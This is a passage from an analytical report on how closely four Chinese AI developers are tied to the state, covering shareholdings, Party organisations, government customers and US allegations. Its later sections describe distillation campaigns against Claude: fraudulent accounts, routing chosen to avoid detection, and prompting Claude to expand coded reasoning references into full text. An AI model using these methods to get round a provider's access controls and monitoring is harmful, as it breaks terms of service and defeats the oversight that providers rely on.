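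Shareholders with a combined 10% can also call a special meeting, and one with 1% can put a proposal on the agenda. The five funds together hold just under 10%, but would exceed that threshold with Huakong Technology Transfer. Such a group could publicly embarrass the management and force a vote, though it would probably lose the vote.

### Special rights, directors and the Party organisation

Zhipu's published articles of association give no government fund a veto, a board seat or extra votes, so there is no golden share in the parent company. Early investors in start-ups often have vetoes, but the Hong Kong exchange generally requires such rights to end when a company lists. A special stake in a subsidiary, like the one at ByteDance, would not appear in the parent's articles. Zhipu's main subsidiaries include one in Tianjin with registered capital of 950 million yuan.

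Zhipu had nine directors at the time of the June meeting. Three were executives, including Liu and the chief executive, Zhang Peng, and three were independent. The others were the co-founder Li Juanzi, Li Jiaqing of the venture-capital firm Legend Capital, and Wang Meng. Zhipu's lists of directors do not show which shareholder, if any, proposed each one, so it is unclear from them whether a city fund is represented on the board.

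Article 13 of Zhipu's articles of association provides for a Party organisation in words that closely follow the Company Law. State-owned enterprises usually devote a chapter of their articles to the Party committee and its role in decisions, but Zhipu's have no such chapter. On paper, its Party organisation has the same standing as one at any private company, but the articles do not show who its secretary is or whether that person also runs part of the business.

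### Customers who run the models themselves

Zhipu's revenue more than doubled in 2025, to 724 million yuan. According to its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, 534 million yuan of this, or 73.7%, came from on-premises systems, which Zhipu installs on machines that the customer controls. That share was down from 84.5% in 2024. The rest came from cloud services, which customers reach over the internet.

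The announcement also splits revenue by product, but neither breakdown separates public bodies and state-owned firms from private customers. The 73.7% is not the state's share, since private companies buy on-premises systems too and a government office may use the cloud. The state's share is probably large, though. The Straits Times' *China's OpenAI rival Zhipu rises after $715 million IPO* reported that Zhipu mainly serves Chinese institutions, and that state-owned enterprises prefer customised systems to the public cloud. JP Morgan's analysts, as summarised by the investor site Longport, expect finance, government and energy customers to keep buying on-premises systems because they are sensitive about their data. The state owns most of China's largest finance and energy companies.

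The Straits Times also reported that backing from local government funds and large technology companies helped Zhipu win contracts from state-owned enterprises. If so, the funds help bring Zhipu customers as well as money, and its ties to state investors and state customers reinforce each other. A city that owns shares in a supplier has a reason to recommend it, and the supplier has a reason to keep the city happy if it relies on those recommendations.

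Selling to a public body in this way creates a different dependence from running a consumer app. An app has millions of users, so no single one matters much to its income. The government's power over it comes mainly from regulation, since officials can order changes or remove it from app stores, and from the user data on the developer's servers. An on-premises customer keeps its data on its own machines, so the developer may hold little that the security services could ask for. But the customer can specify what the system must do, which chips it must run on and what it must refuse to answer. It can also delay payment or give the next upgrade to a rival.

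This kind of work also takes up engineers' time. Zhipu's gross margin for on-premises systems, the share of the price left after direct costs, fell from 66.0% to 48.8% in 2025, which Zhipu attributed to spending more resources on meeting customers' needs. Staff who spend months fitting a model to a ministry's or a power company's systems also learn what its officials want. This matters to people outside China who are worried about Zhipu's priorities, but it does not by itself put foreign users' data at risk.

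Zhipu's dependence on these customers is falling as its cloud business grows. Cloud revenue nearly quadrupled in 2025, and Bansal (2026), of the financial-data company S&P Global, reported that analysts expected it to overtake on-premises revenue in 2026. Zhipu's platform for developers had 4 million registered users in March 2026 and nearly 7 million by August, according to TechNode's *Zhipu's API User Base Nears 7 Million* (2026). Many of these users may have paid nothing, but a subscription for programmers had over 242,000 paying customers by the time of the annual results. The growth of the cloud business benefits foreign buyers by making Zhipu less reliant on Chinese institutions for income, but it also means that more data from users abroad will pass through a service subject to Chinese law.

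### OpenAI's account of Zhipu

The best-known description of Zhipu as an arm of Chinese policy comes from its American competitor OpenAI. In *Chinese Progress at the Front*, a June 2025 newsletter for policymakers in Washington, OpenAI wrote that Zhipu had received more than $1.4 billion in state-backed investment, had numerous government procurement contracts and had helped set national AI standards. It also noted that Zhipu's leaders often meet Party officials, including Premier Li Qiang, and that the United States had put the company on the Entity List that January for advancing China's military modernisation.

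The newsletter was mainly about Zhipu's sales abroad. OpenAI's analysts found that Zhipu was offering governments and state-owned firms in South-east Asia, the Middle East and Kenya their own national language models, along with advice on governing AI. Some offers combined Zhipu's models with Huawei hardware to run on the customer's premises. OpenAI said the aim was to lock Chinese systems and standards into emerging markets before American or European rivals could do the same. It conceded that the projects were much smaller than Stargate, its own data-centre programme.

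Quartz's *OpenAI says a Chinese startup is gaining ground* reported that OpenAI and Zhipu were both pursuing governments that want "sovereign AI", meaning models and computers under their own control. According to Axios' *OpenAI flags China's global ambitions* (2025), OpenAI had announced its first such deal only a month before, with the United Arab Emirates, which it had listed among Zhipu's targets. A warning about a rival's links to Beijing could help OpenAI win contracts and gain support in Washington, so its claims need checking one by one.

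OpenAI's figure of $1.4 billion in state-backed investment by June 2025 looks too high. According to Zhipu's prospectus, the company had raised the equivalent of roughly $1.15 billion by December, before its listing, from investors of every kind, including Tencent, Meituan and a fund of the Saudi oil company Aramco. Some of that money came in after OpenAI's newsletter, so state-backed investors cannot have put $1.4 billion into shares by June. OpenAI did not explain the figure. It may have counted whole funding rounds in which state funds took part, sums that cities had announced but not yet paid, or subsidies and investments in subsidiaries.

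The claim about contracts is plausible given the kind of systems Zhipu sells, but OpenAI did not name a contract, buyer or price. As with DeepSeek, award notices naming the company as supplier would be much better evidence.

Zhipu confirms much of what OpenAI wrote about its foreign business. OpenAI quoted Liu Debing as hoping to "contribute China's AI power to the world". In its 2025 results, Zhipu advertises exporting "national-level large model infrastructure" under the name of sovereign AI. It does not report how much it earns from such projects. Zhipu rejected the military allegation in January 2025, saying the Entity List decision had no factual basis.

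Unlike someone who uses Zhipu's website, a government that buys one of these national models may be able to keep its data in its own data centre. But it will probably depend on Zhipu for updates and on Huawei for spare parts, which could give Beijing some leverage in a dispute. Governments that buy the equivalent package from OpenAI face a similar risk with Washington.

### The claim that Zhipu is the most state-tied of the four

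Shareholdings and customers are the strongest evidence for this claim. State funds hold at least 9% of Zhipu's shares and can vote all of those shares, which gives them about forty times the voting power that the state is known to hold in DeepSeek. Most of Zhipu's income comes from institutions in China, and state-owned firms are prominent among them. Alibaba may well sell more to public bodies in absolute terms, but it is a far larger company, so it probably depends less on those customers and they have less influence over it.

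City funds usually invest for local growth and rarely try to direct research. Cities compete for promising companies and expect offices, jobs, tax revenue and data centres in return. Zhipu's shareholders fit this pattern. The company set up its Tianjin subsidiary in October 2024, and by the end of January 2025 a Tianjin fund was its largest state investor. Beijing, Tianjin, Hangzhou and Chengdu have different interests because they compete for Zhipu's laboratories, so it would be a mistake to treat their combined stakes as those of one shareholder with one plan.

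The legal form of the funds also puts some distance between officials and the company. All five funds in the table are limited partnerships, and under Zhipu's articles a partnership votes through its managing partner, which may be a professional investment firm whose job is to make a profit. The five stakes were worth about HK$90 billion at the June 2026 valuation of HK$1 trillion, so the cities also have a lot to lose if foreign customers come to see Zhipu as a government laboratory.

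Zhipu's products support the same conclusion. Its programming subscription competes with American products for customers worldwide, which a district government in Beijing is unlikely to have asked for. Its work adapting GLM models to Chinese chips matches national policy, but the Entity List had already made American chips much harder for Zhipu to get.

The objection is persuasive for research but weaker for other things a city might want. A fund that never comments on model design could still ask Zhipu to open a data centre, take part in a local government project or send its founders to an official event. Such requests would rarely leave a public record. If the central government wanted the cities to act together, the Party could instruct the officials responsible for the funds. So the funds give the state more ways to influence Zhipu than it has at DeepSeek, but there is no public evidence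 that the funds have steered Zhipu's research.

Zhipu also needs the cities' money less than it did. In 2025 it spent 3.2 billion yuan on research and development, more than four times its revenue, so it depended even more on investors than on customers, and city funds were among the few willing to invest large sums. By July 2026 it could raise money on the stock market instead. The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI launches US$4 billion Hong Kong shares offering* reported that it was seeking more than three times as much in one sale as it had raised in total as a private company. It also plans to raise 15 billion yuan through a second listing in Shanghai, according to Caixin's *Zhipu Seeks $2.2 Billion Shanghai Listing to Fuel AI Expansion* (2026). Each sale of new shares will reduce the cities' percentage stake. Their funds can first sell their shares in January 2027, and what they do then will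 help show whether they invested for profit or to keep influence over the company.

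## Alibaba, its Party committee and its government business

Alibaba's parent company has no known state shareholder with as much influence as the city funds that can affect a vote at Zhipu. Alibaba was founded in 1999 and has been listed in New York since 2014 and in Hong Kong since 2019. Officials deal with it mainly as regulators and customers, and it has a Party committee among its staff.

### Shareholders and partners

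In its annual report to American regulators, Alibaba must name any shareholder known to hold 5% or more of its shares. Alibaba (2026) listed none as of 18 May 2026. Its directors and executive officers together held 1.9%, most of it controlled by the chairman, Joe Tsai. A state investor could hold a smaller stake without being listed. China Investment Corporation bought shares in 2012, before the New York listing. Since September 2024, eligible mainland investors have been able to buy the Hong Kong shares through a trading link with the mainland exchanges.

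When Alibaba sued the Pentagon in June 2026, it called its shareholder base "dominated" by American institutions such as JPMorgan, Citigroup and BlackRock, according to ETV Bharat's *Alibaba Sues Pentagon Over Blacklist Designation* (2026). "Dominated" may be too strong, because shareholders with registered addresses in the United States held 22.4% of the shares in May. Many of them are banks and brokers that hold shares for clients, who may live anywhere.

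Each share carries one vote, but the Alibaba Partnership, a group of 18 founders and senior managers, has the exclusive right to nominate up to a simple majority of the directors. If the shareholders reject one of its nominees, it can appoint someone else to serve until the next annual meeting. It has nominated four of the ten current directors and could appoint three more at any time without shareholder approval, which would give it seven of 13 seats. Removing its nomination right would take 95% of the votes cast at a shareholders' meeting.

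Each member of the partnership has one vote, and a committee of five proposes the board nominees. Tsai and Jack Ma, the co-founder who long ran the company, can stay on that committee indefinitely. A state fund could therefore buy many shares on the market and still not control the board. But the arrangement also concentrates power in a few people, most of whom run businesses in China, and the authorities can pressure each of them individually.

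Alibaba's legal structure gives the state further leverage. China restricts foreign ownership of internet businesses, so separate firms owned by Chinese citizens, or by those citizens' companies, hold the licences. Alibaba's parent company in the Cayman Islands, whose shareholders include foreign investors, controls these firms by contract. Its claim on them therefore depends on the authorities continuing to accept the contracts.

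### Where Qwen sits in the group

Qwen is a family of products inside Alibaba, whereas DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot are separate companies with their own shareholders. In its annual report, Alibaba places its foundation models, the service that sells access to them and its AI apps in a unit called the Alibaba Token Hub Business Group. Its cloud division supplies much of the computing power, and its chip subsidiary, T-Head, makes processors for training and running the models.

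Alibaba's most senior managers have taken a direct part in its AI work. When Lin Junyang, who led Qwen, resigned in March 2026, Alibaba set up a task force under chief executive Eddie Wu, chief technology officer Wu Zeming and Zhou Jingren, head of its Tongyi AI laboratory, according to VnExpress's *Alibaba forms task force to boost AI development after Qwen chief's exit* (2026). Caixin's *Alibaba Revamps AI Structure With New Tech Committee* (2026) reported that Eddie Wu took charge of a new group-wide technology committee for AI a month later. Eddie Wu and Wu Zeming sit on the five-member partnership committee. Zhou became a partner in October 2025, according to Caixin's *Alibaba Adds Cloud Unit Executive to Top Leadership Group* (2026).

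Officials can therefore put pressure on the people who run Qwen through any part of Alibaba. An official who wanted something from the Qwen team could threaten a licence held by Alibaba's shopping or video business, and those businesses have far more to lose than a start-up with a single product.

The Qwen app also gives Alibaba more personal data than a chatbot alone would. Alibaba launched it in November 2025 and reported 295 million monthly users for its consumer Qwen services by March 2026. The app works with the group's shopping, food-delivery and map services and with the payment app Alipay, so one company may hold a person's questions alongside their purchases and movements. People who run downloaded Qwen weights on their own machines don't send Alibaba this data.

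### The Party committee

Little about Alibaba's Party committee is on the public record, though it is often cited as evidence of state control. CCAS's *CCP HAS COMMITTEES IN 1.585 MILLION OR MORE THAN 40 PER CENT* gives one of the few accounts, at third hand, summarising a Voice of America report that cited Chinese official media. According to this account, Alibaba at first had a committee only at its Hangzhou headquarters. The Beijing office, which became a second headquarters in 2016, had only a Party branch until Alibaba set up a committee there too. Party members made up more than 30% of the Beijing staff.

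That share is high, since fewer than one Chinese adult in ten belongs to the Party. But universities recruit many students into the Party, and Alibaba hires graduates. The change from a branch to a committee is less significant than it may seem, because Party rules generally provide for a committee once an organisation has about 100 members. An office where 30% of staff are members would reach that number with only a few hundred employees.

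A Party committee in a private company typically organises political study, admits new members, and runs volunteer and welfare activities. It can also recommend people for public honours and advisory bodies, which some managers value. A more ambitious committee could use its meetings to pass on officials' wishes and learn what managers are planning.

Outsiders cannot easily tell which kind of committee Alibaba has. The annual report lists no Party post for any of the 18 partners, though a partner could hold one that is not listed. The *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, disclosed in 2018 that Ma is a Party member. In 2019 the city of Hangzhou assigned officials to work with 100 local companies, including Alibaba. The city said they would help the companies deal with government, but critics suspected that the officials would also monitor the companies.

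There is no publicly documented case of the committee changing a product, a contract or an appointment at Alibaba. Events in 2020 suggest that its influence over the company was then quite weak. That October, Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised China's financial regulators, although he was a Party member and the company had a Party committee. When China's leadership wanted to discipline the company, it acted through regulators. The committee may have gained influence since then, but this has not been shown publicly.

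### Golden shares in two subsidiaries

State funds hold golden shares in two Alibaba units, which Inquirer's *China acquires 'golden shares' in two Alibaba units* traced through business registration records. In September 2022 a vehicle of the state-owned Zhejiang Media Group bought 1% of Youku Film and Television, a unit of Alibaba's video business. The media group put Jin Jun, a manager from one of its subsidiaries, on the unit's board. That December a company under a fund set up by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, bought 1% of the other unit, Guangzhou Lujiao.

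The corporate-data firm Sayari (2026) dates the Lujiao purchase to January 2023. It found that a new director there, Zhou Mo, shares a name with a mid-level official at the regulator. They could be the same person, since a regulator's fund might well appoint one of its own officials, but the shared name does not prove it. Sayari concluded that the regulator used the purchase to tighten control over content at Youku and at UCWeb, a web browser.

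The directors at both units are publicly recorded, but outsiders cannot tell whether either stake also carries a veto, because private subsidiaries seldom publish their articles of association.

These stakes are in businesses that fit their purpose under Chinese rules. In 2017 the internet regulator provided for "special management shares" in companies that supply online news, and a video site and a browser both put news and commentary in front of large audiences. Neither known stake is in the cloud division or the Qwen business. The one in Guangzhou Lujiao is closer to AI, because Quark, Alibaba's AI search and assistant app, grew out of the UCWeb browser business, but it is unclear whether Lujiao has any say over Quark.

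The regulator needs a golden share in Qwen less than it needed one in Youku, because the 2023 rules on generative AI already give it power over any chatbot offered to the Chinese public.

### Power without shares

Chinese regulators have altered Alibaba's businesses several times without owning any of them. In 2010 the central bank issued rules for payment companies that set out a clear route to a licence only for firms with Chinese owners. Alibaba had large foreign shareholders, so in 2011 its managers moved Alipay out of the group, and Alipay obtained a licence that May. Yahoo, then a major shareholder, complained that it had learned of the transfer too late. Jack Ma ended up with most of the shares in Alipay's parent, now called Ant Group, so he had his own reasons to favour the transfer.

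Ant was preparing what would have been the largest stock-market listing ever when Ma gave his speech in Shanghai in October 2020. He accused Chinese banks of thinking like pawnshops and said that regulation was stifling innovation. Regulators summoned him and Ant's managers, and on 3 November the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing, two days before trading was due to start. The antitrust authority then investigated Alibaba for making merchants sell only on its platforms. It fined the company 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) in April 2021, 4% of its 2019 sales in China, and approved the results of its reforms in September 2024, according to Caproasia's *Alibaba Group Founder, Jack Ma*.

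The regulators had real grounds for both cases. Ant arranged enormous numbers of consumer loans while banks carried most of the risk, and competition authorities in many countries would object to forced exclusivity. But the first decision came so soon after the speech that many investors concluded the leadership was also punishing Ma. He largely disappeared from public view for months. A restructuring completed in December 2023 ended his control of Ant. Alibaba, which holds 33% of Ant, reports that no shareholder now controls the company.

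Relations improved when Beijing wanted private companies to invest again. Ma's invitation to Xi Jinping's symposium in February 2025 was the clearest public sign. A week later Alibaba announced that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud computing and AI over three years. The plan matched what Beijing wanted, but Alibaba also had strong commercial reasons for it because demand for AI computing was rising fast. Alibaba's cloud sales to outside customers grew by 40% in the last quarter of its 2026 fiscal year.

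Executives at every Chinese technology company know this history, and it probably affects their decisions more than any Party committee does. A manager who expects punishment may avoid offending officials without being told to, which leaves outsiders nothing to document. Alibaba faces a greater threat than DeepSeek because more of its income depends on licences and regulators' tolerance. But Alibaba employs more than 131,000 people and runs services that much of the country uses every day, which gives Beijing a reason not to damage it.

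### Cloud contracts and city management

Alibaba's best-known public project is City Brain, which it began in Hangzhou in 2016. The system collects data from traffic cameras and other sensors, analyses it on Alibaba's cloud and adjusts traffic lights. In 2017 the science ministry chose Alibaba to lead a national AI platform for city management. Other Chinese cities bought versions of the system, and Kuala Lumpur announced its own in 2018. Alibaba also adapted DingTalk, its office-messaging app, for officials in Zhejiang, its home province. In 2019 people at the company told reporters that one of its teams had developed *Xuexi Qiangguo*, an app on which Party members earn points for studying Xi's ideas.

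Some of the work involves the police. In 2022 an anonymous seller offered a database taken from the Shanghai police and said to cover a billion people. Security researchers traced it to a server on Alibaba's cloud, and the city authorities reportedly summoned managers from the cloud division. In 2020 Alibaba had removed from its cloud website a description of software that could pick out Uyghur faces. The company said the feature had been a trial and no customer had used it.

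The scale of this business is unknown because Alibaba does not report its income from public bodies separately. The cloud division served about 67% of the companies on China's domestic stock exchanges in fiscal 2026, and the state controls many of them. But the group's total revenue was about a trillion yuan, more than a thousand times Zhipu's 2025 revenue, so even very large government contracts would be a small part of it.

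Alibaba also competes with the state-owned China Telecom and China Mobile to sell cloud services to government offices. In 2021 the city of Tianjin told the companies it controls to move their data from clouds run by private companies, including Alibaba, to a state-run one. This suggests that Tianjin officials did not regard Alibaba as an arm of the state.

Alibaba's government contracts matter to foreign users mostly because of the relationships they create. Staff who maintain a city's systems know the officials in charge of them, and the security services can approach people they already deal with more easily than strangers. The contracts do not show that Alibaba handles foreign customers' data the same way as government data, or stores it in the same place. Its cloud had data centres in 34 regions worldwide in March 2026, but Chinese law still binds the company's staff in China, who may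 be able to access some of its systems abroad.

### The White House memo of November 2025

In mid-November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported on a White House national security memo that accused Alibaba of supporting Chinese military operations against American targets. The memo included declassified top-secret intelligence, according to Free Malaysia Today's *White House says Alibaba helping Chinese military target US, FT reports* (2025). The memo also alleged that Alibaba gave customers' internet addresses, Wi-Fi information and payment records to the Chinese authorities and the army, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Alibaba denies report it helps China's military target US*.

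Outsiders could check almost none of the memo's claims. The newspaper said it could not verify them, and GMT Eight's *White House Memo Links Alibaba to Chinese Military Targeting US* (2025) noted that the newspaper did not publish the full memo. Bloomberg's *White House Memo Claims Alibaba Has China Military Ties, FT Says* (2025) reported that the memo gave no details of the targets. Alibaba called the report "completely false" and described the leak as a malicious attempt to undermine President Trump's trade deal with China, agreed about two weeks earlier.

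Alibaba's complaint about motive is plausible but does not rebut the allegation, because a faction in Washington could have leaked accurate intelligence to damage a deal it disliked. Trivium China (2025), a research firm, suggested another possible motive. Several large American technology companies were using Qwen models, and Trivium asked whether Washington wanted a reason to act against suppliers of Chinese open models.

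John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee that had earlier reported on DeepSeek, treated the report as confirmation. He argued in House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2025) that Alibaba has "no choice" but to hand over customer data and software vulnerabilities, or it would face serious consequences "just like Jack Ma did". Ma's case shows that the state can punish Alibaba, but regulators acted against him after a speech about finance, and nothing public suggests that he had refused a request for data. The one well-documented dispute over a vulnerability, the Log4j case, began because Alibaba's engineers told the software's maintainers abroad before they told the industry ministry. The ministry's reaction gave Alibaba a strong reason to report sooner next time. This gives some support to Moolenaar's fear about the future, but not to the claim that Alibaba was already helping.

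The Pentagon put Alibaba on the 1260H list in June 2026. Business Standard's *Alibaba sues Pentagon in bid to remove 'Chinese military company' label* reports that the grounds were affiliations with two government bodies, not the acts described in the memo, so the listing did not make the case clearer.

If the allegation is true, it would be a strong reason to distrust Alibaba's hosted services, since a company that gave the army payment records could also give it conversations with Qwen. The published accounts of the memo contain no claims about the models themselves.

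### Stakes in rival developers

Alibaba also owns parts of its competitors. In the year to March 2024 it paid about $800 million for some 36% of Moonshot, partly in credits for its own cloud services. Later funding rounds will have changed that percentage. Alibaba also led a 2024 funding round at MiniMax, another Chinese model developer, and both it and Ant invested in Zhipu in 2023.

Start-ups that Alibaba invests in tend to become its customers. Its cloud revenue from companies it has invested in, excluding Ant, rose from 984 million yuan in fiscal 2024 to 9.4 billion in fiscal 2026. Alibaba does not name these companies, and some may have nothing to do with AI. But AI developers probably account for much of the increase, because few other kinds of business need so much more computing power within two years.

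These stakes make it harder to treat the four developers as separate choices. A buyer who picks Moonshot's Kimi to avoid Alibaba is still using a product from a company in which Alibaba has a large stake, and Kimi may run on Alibaba's cloud. Officials who wanted to slow a start-up could pressure the company that supplies its computing power. US restrictions on Alibaba could also hurt start-ups that rely on it, whatever their own ties to the state.

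Alibaba's investments do not give it control of these companies. Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi compete for the same customers, and Moonshot has other large investors, including Tencent, who would object if Alibaba ran it for Qwen's benefit. Moonshot also does not acquire Alibaba's links with the state by accepting its investment. Alibaba's Party committee has no authority over Moonshot's staff, and any Party organisation they form would answer to the local Party authorities in Beijing.

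## Moonshot AI and its investors

Alibaba is the largest known outside investor in Moonshot AI, but it invested before the start-up raised most of its funding. Moonshot has raised more than $7 billion since late 2025 from investors including at least one state-owned company.

Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot in Beijing in 2023. He had taught at Tsinghua University, where Zhipu began, and worked for Google and Meta, according to Verdict's *Chinese chatbot maker Moonshot AI secures $2bn new funding*. Moonshot sells subscriptions to its Kimi chatbot and charges developers for access to the models behind it. It kept its early models closed, but began publishing open models after DeepSeek's drew attention, including K2 in July 2025. By May 2026, K2.6 was the second most used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, according to iAfrica's *China's Moonshot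 AI Raises $2 Billion at $20 Billion Valuation*.

Moonshot presented Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and released its weights on 27 July. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was then the largest open-weight model. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reported that it beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on several benchmarks but trailed the newer Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Within days Moonshot stopped accepting new users because it was short of computing power.

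### Private and state money

Moonshot is private and does not publish a list of shareholders, so outsiders rely on announcements and leaks. The Chinese company register may not help much, because start-ups that take foreign money often do so through an offshore parent company, and the register does not show who owns the parent. Moonshot has not disclosed what share of the votes Yang holds.

| Round | Amount raised | Valuation | Investors named |
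|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | $500 million | $4.3 billion | IDG (lead, $150 million), Alibaba, Tencent, Wang Huiwen |
| Early 2026 | $700 million | $10 billion | None |
| May 2026 | About $2 billion | About $20 billion | Long-Z (lead), China Mobile, Tsinghua Capital, CPE Yuanfeng |
| July 2026 | $3.5 billion | $35 billion | None |

The Decoder's *Moonshot AI closes $500 million Series C to fund Kimi-K3 development* gives the details of the first round, and a Bloomberg story carried as *China's Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026) gives those of the last. The valuation in the Bloomberg headline is in Singapore dollars. The list is probably incomplete. Huafeng Capital, which advised some of the investors, put the total for the six months to May at $3.9 billion, about $700 million more than the first three rounds combined. According to Verdict, Moonshot sought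 another $1 billion after the $700 million round, which may explain the gap.

Most of the named investors are private. IDG is a venture-capital firm, Wang Huiwen co-founded the food-delivery company Meituan, and Long-Z is Meituan's investment arm. The clear exception is state-owned China Mobile, which also invested in DeepSeek a few months later. CPE Yuanfeng began as a private-equity arm of the state-owned CITIC group but now operates separately, and Tsinghua Capital appears from its name to be linked to the public university.

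China Mobile's stake must be small. Investors in the May round together bought about 10% of Moonshot. If Long-Z invested the most, as lead investors normally do, China Mobile received less than 5%. The July round then diluted every earlier holding by about a tenth. Moonshot has not disclosed whether China Mobile has information rights or a veto.

The National AI Industry Investment Fund has reportedly backed Moonshot too, but the evidence is thin. Huafeng's list for May does not include the fund, and Bloomberg's account of the July round names no investors. The fund could have joined in July or later, since Moonshot was already seeking another round at a $50 billion valuation. None of these accounts gives the size, price or terms of a stake, so it is unclear whether the fund would have a vote, as it does at DeepSeek, or any special rights.

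Moonshot may soon have to publish much of this, because in July it was planning to list in Hong Kong as early as 2026.

### The Party organisation and government customers

Moonshot very probably has enough Party members to form a branch, because it recruits graduates of Chinese universities. Private companies seldom announce their branches or name the secretaries, so Moonshot could have one even though none has been publicly reported.

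Moonshot's annual recurring revenue, an estimate of yearly sales based on current subscriptions and usage, passed $200 million in April 2026 and reached $300 million in June. Huafeng attributed the growth to paid subscriptions and developers' use of the models. This suggests that Moonshot depends less on sales to institutions than Zhipu does, but Moonshot does not publish a list of its customers, and government contracts could make up a small part of its sales.

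People working for the state use Kimi. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a user, probably affiliated with the PLA, who gave Kimi surveillance-camera records of one person in Chengdu and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. It also describes an engineer who used Kimi while building an internal system for a large state-owned enterprise. Neither case is evidence of a contract, since both people may simply have opened accounts, and Moonshot may not have known who they were.

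### The first distillation accusation

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones. The dispute is over allegations that Chinese companies secretly distil American models, against the owners' terms of service.

OpenAI had complained about distillation since early 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of running organised campaigns against its Claude models. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 3.4 million of the exchanges to Moonshot and said they targeted skills such as coding and using software tools.

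Anthropic attributed the campaigns to the three companies by matching IP addresses, payment patterns and other traces, and said that some industry partners had seen the same activity. In Moonshot's case, data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. That is fairly specific evidence, but Anthropic did not publish the underlying records. None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed covered the accusation.

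Anthropic competes with these companies, and it used the findings to argue for tighter controls on chip exports. Fortune (2026) discussed Anthropic's complaint alongside the company's own copyright settlement, since American developers also trained their models on other people's work without asking. Both points are reasons to want outside confirmation, though neither makes the accusation false.

The closest link to the state in Anthropic's February account concerns DeepSeek, whose staff allegedly asked Claude for "censorship-safe alternatives" to questions about dissidents and Party leaders, probably to train DeepSeek's models to avoid these subjects. Every company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public must control such answers, so the alleged requests are evidence of a legal obligation these companies share, but they do not show that DeepSeek had a special arrangement with officials.

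### The White House statement on Kimi K3

In July 2026, a few days after K3 appeared, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios alleged in a post on X that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build K3, using an internal platform that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. He also alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the United States bars from sale to Chinese companies, and had used such chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (Stan 2026, *White House*).

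Kratsios referred to information the government held but did not publish it. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers pointed to the lack of evidence for distillation, and that some credited K3's own technical innovations. Moonshot did not respond to Bloomberg's requests for comment. Beijing had earlier called similar American complaints groundless.

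Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the American AI-safety group Redwood Research, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. Training on Claude's outputs would explain this, but so would training on web pages that contain a lot of text written by Claude, which need not involve fraudulent accounts. The finding therefore supports the accusation but does not settle it.

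Anthropic's later account only partly supports Kratsios's claim about Fable. In September Anthropic described a large distillation campaign by Moonshot but said that most of the customer requests Moonshot had relayed went to Opus, a different Claude model. It reported only one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos models, and it described Zhipu as the developer targeting Fable.

### Seven developers accused in September

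Anthropic widened its accusation on 10 September to seven Chinese developers, including all four compared here.

| Developer | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | Not accused | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
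| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Accused, no count |
| SenseTime | Not accused | Accused, no count |

The counts measure traffic to Claude, not how much of a model's ability came from it, and they cover different periods. Still, Alibaba accounts for about four-fifths of the September total. Anthropic alleged that Alibaba used Claude's written-out reasoning to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Zhipu allegedly used Claude to clean up reasoning it had already captured, and SenseTime allegedly bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude.

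Anthropic alleged that some customers who thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi were getting answers from Claude. In one ten-day period, according to Anthropic, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan, and it kept at least some of Claude's answers for training. Claude normally returns its reasoning only as a coded reference. Moonshot allegedly saved these references and, in a new session, got Claude to turn them back into the full text.

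DeepSeek allegedly relayed requests too, mainly from people who used its models through outside coding tools. Anthropic also accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi of feeding their users' conversations to Claude to produce training data. Some of these conversations came through services popular with American and European developers and contained names, email addresses and company data. This is the most serious accusation for a foreign buyer of a hosted service, because it concerns developers using customers' data for their own benefit.

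China's commerce ministry had earlier said that similar claims by American security agencies had no factual or legal basis, according to The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*. The ministry also threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese AI companies. On 30 September OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. Two American competitors have now accused the company separately, though both have a commercial interest in the outcome.

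### Rented chips

US export controls largely stop Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's best chips. But current rules give American regulators no broad power over remote access to foreign data centres, according to UA.News' *Moonshot AI sought access to Nvidia Blackwell chips in Europe*, which relayed a CNBC report. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to change this, but the Senate did not. If Moonshot only rented computing time in Thailand, it may have broken no American law. Acquiring the servers, as Kratsios also alleged, would be more serious.

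CNBC's sources said that Moonshot had discussed renting clusters in Europe of at least 8,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB300. One source said the talks took place after the White House statement. Moonshot did not comment. Bloomberg reported that Moonshot also runs much of Kimi on about 20,000 older Nvidia chips supplied through Alibaba, according to Rambler's *Moonshot получила доступ к кластеру из 20 тысяч чипов Nvidia*. Alibaba said the claim that it had supplied Moonshot with H200 chips, one of the older types, was unfounded.

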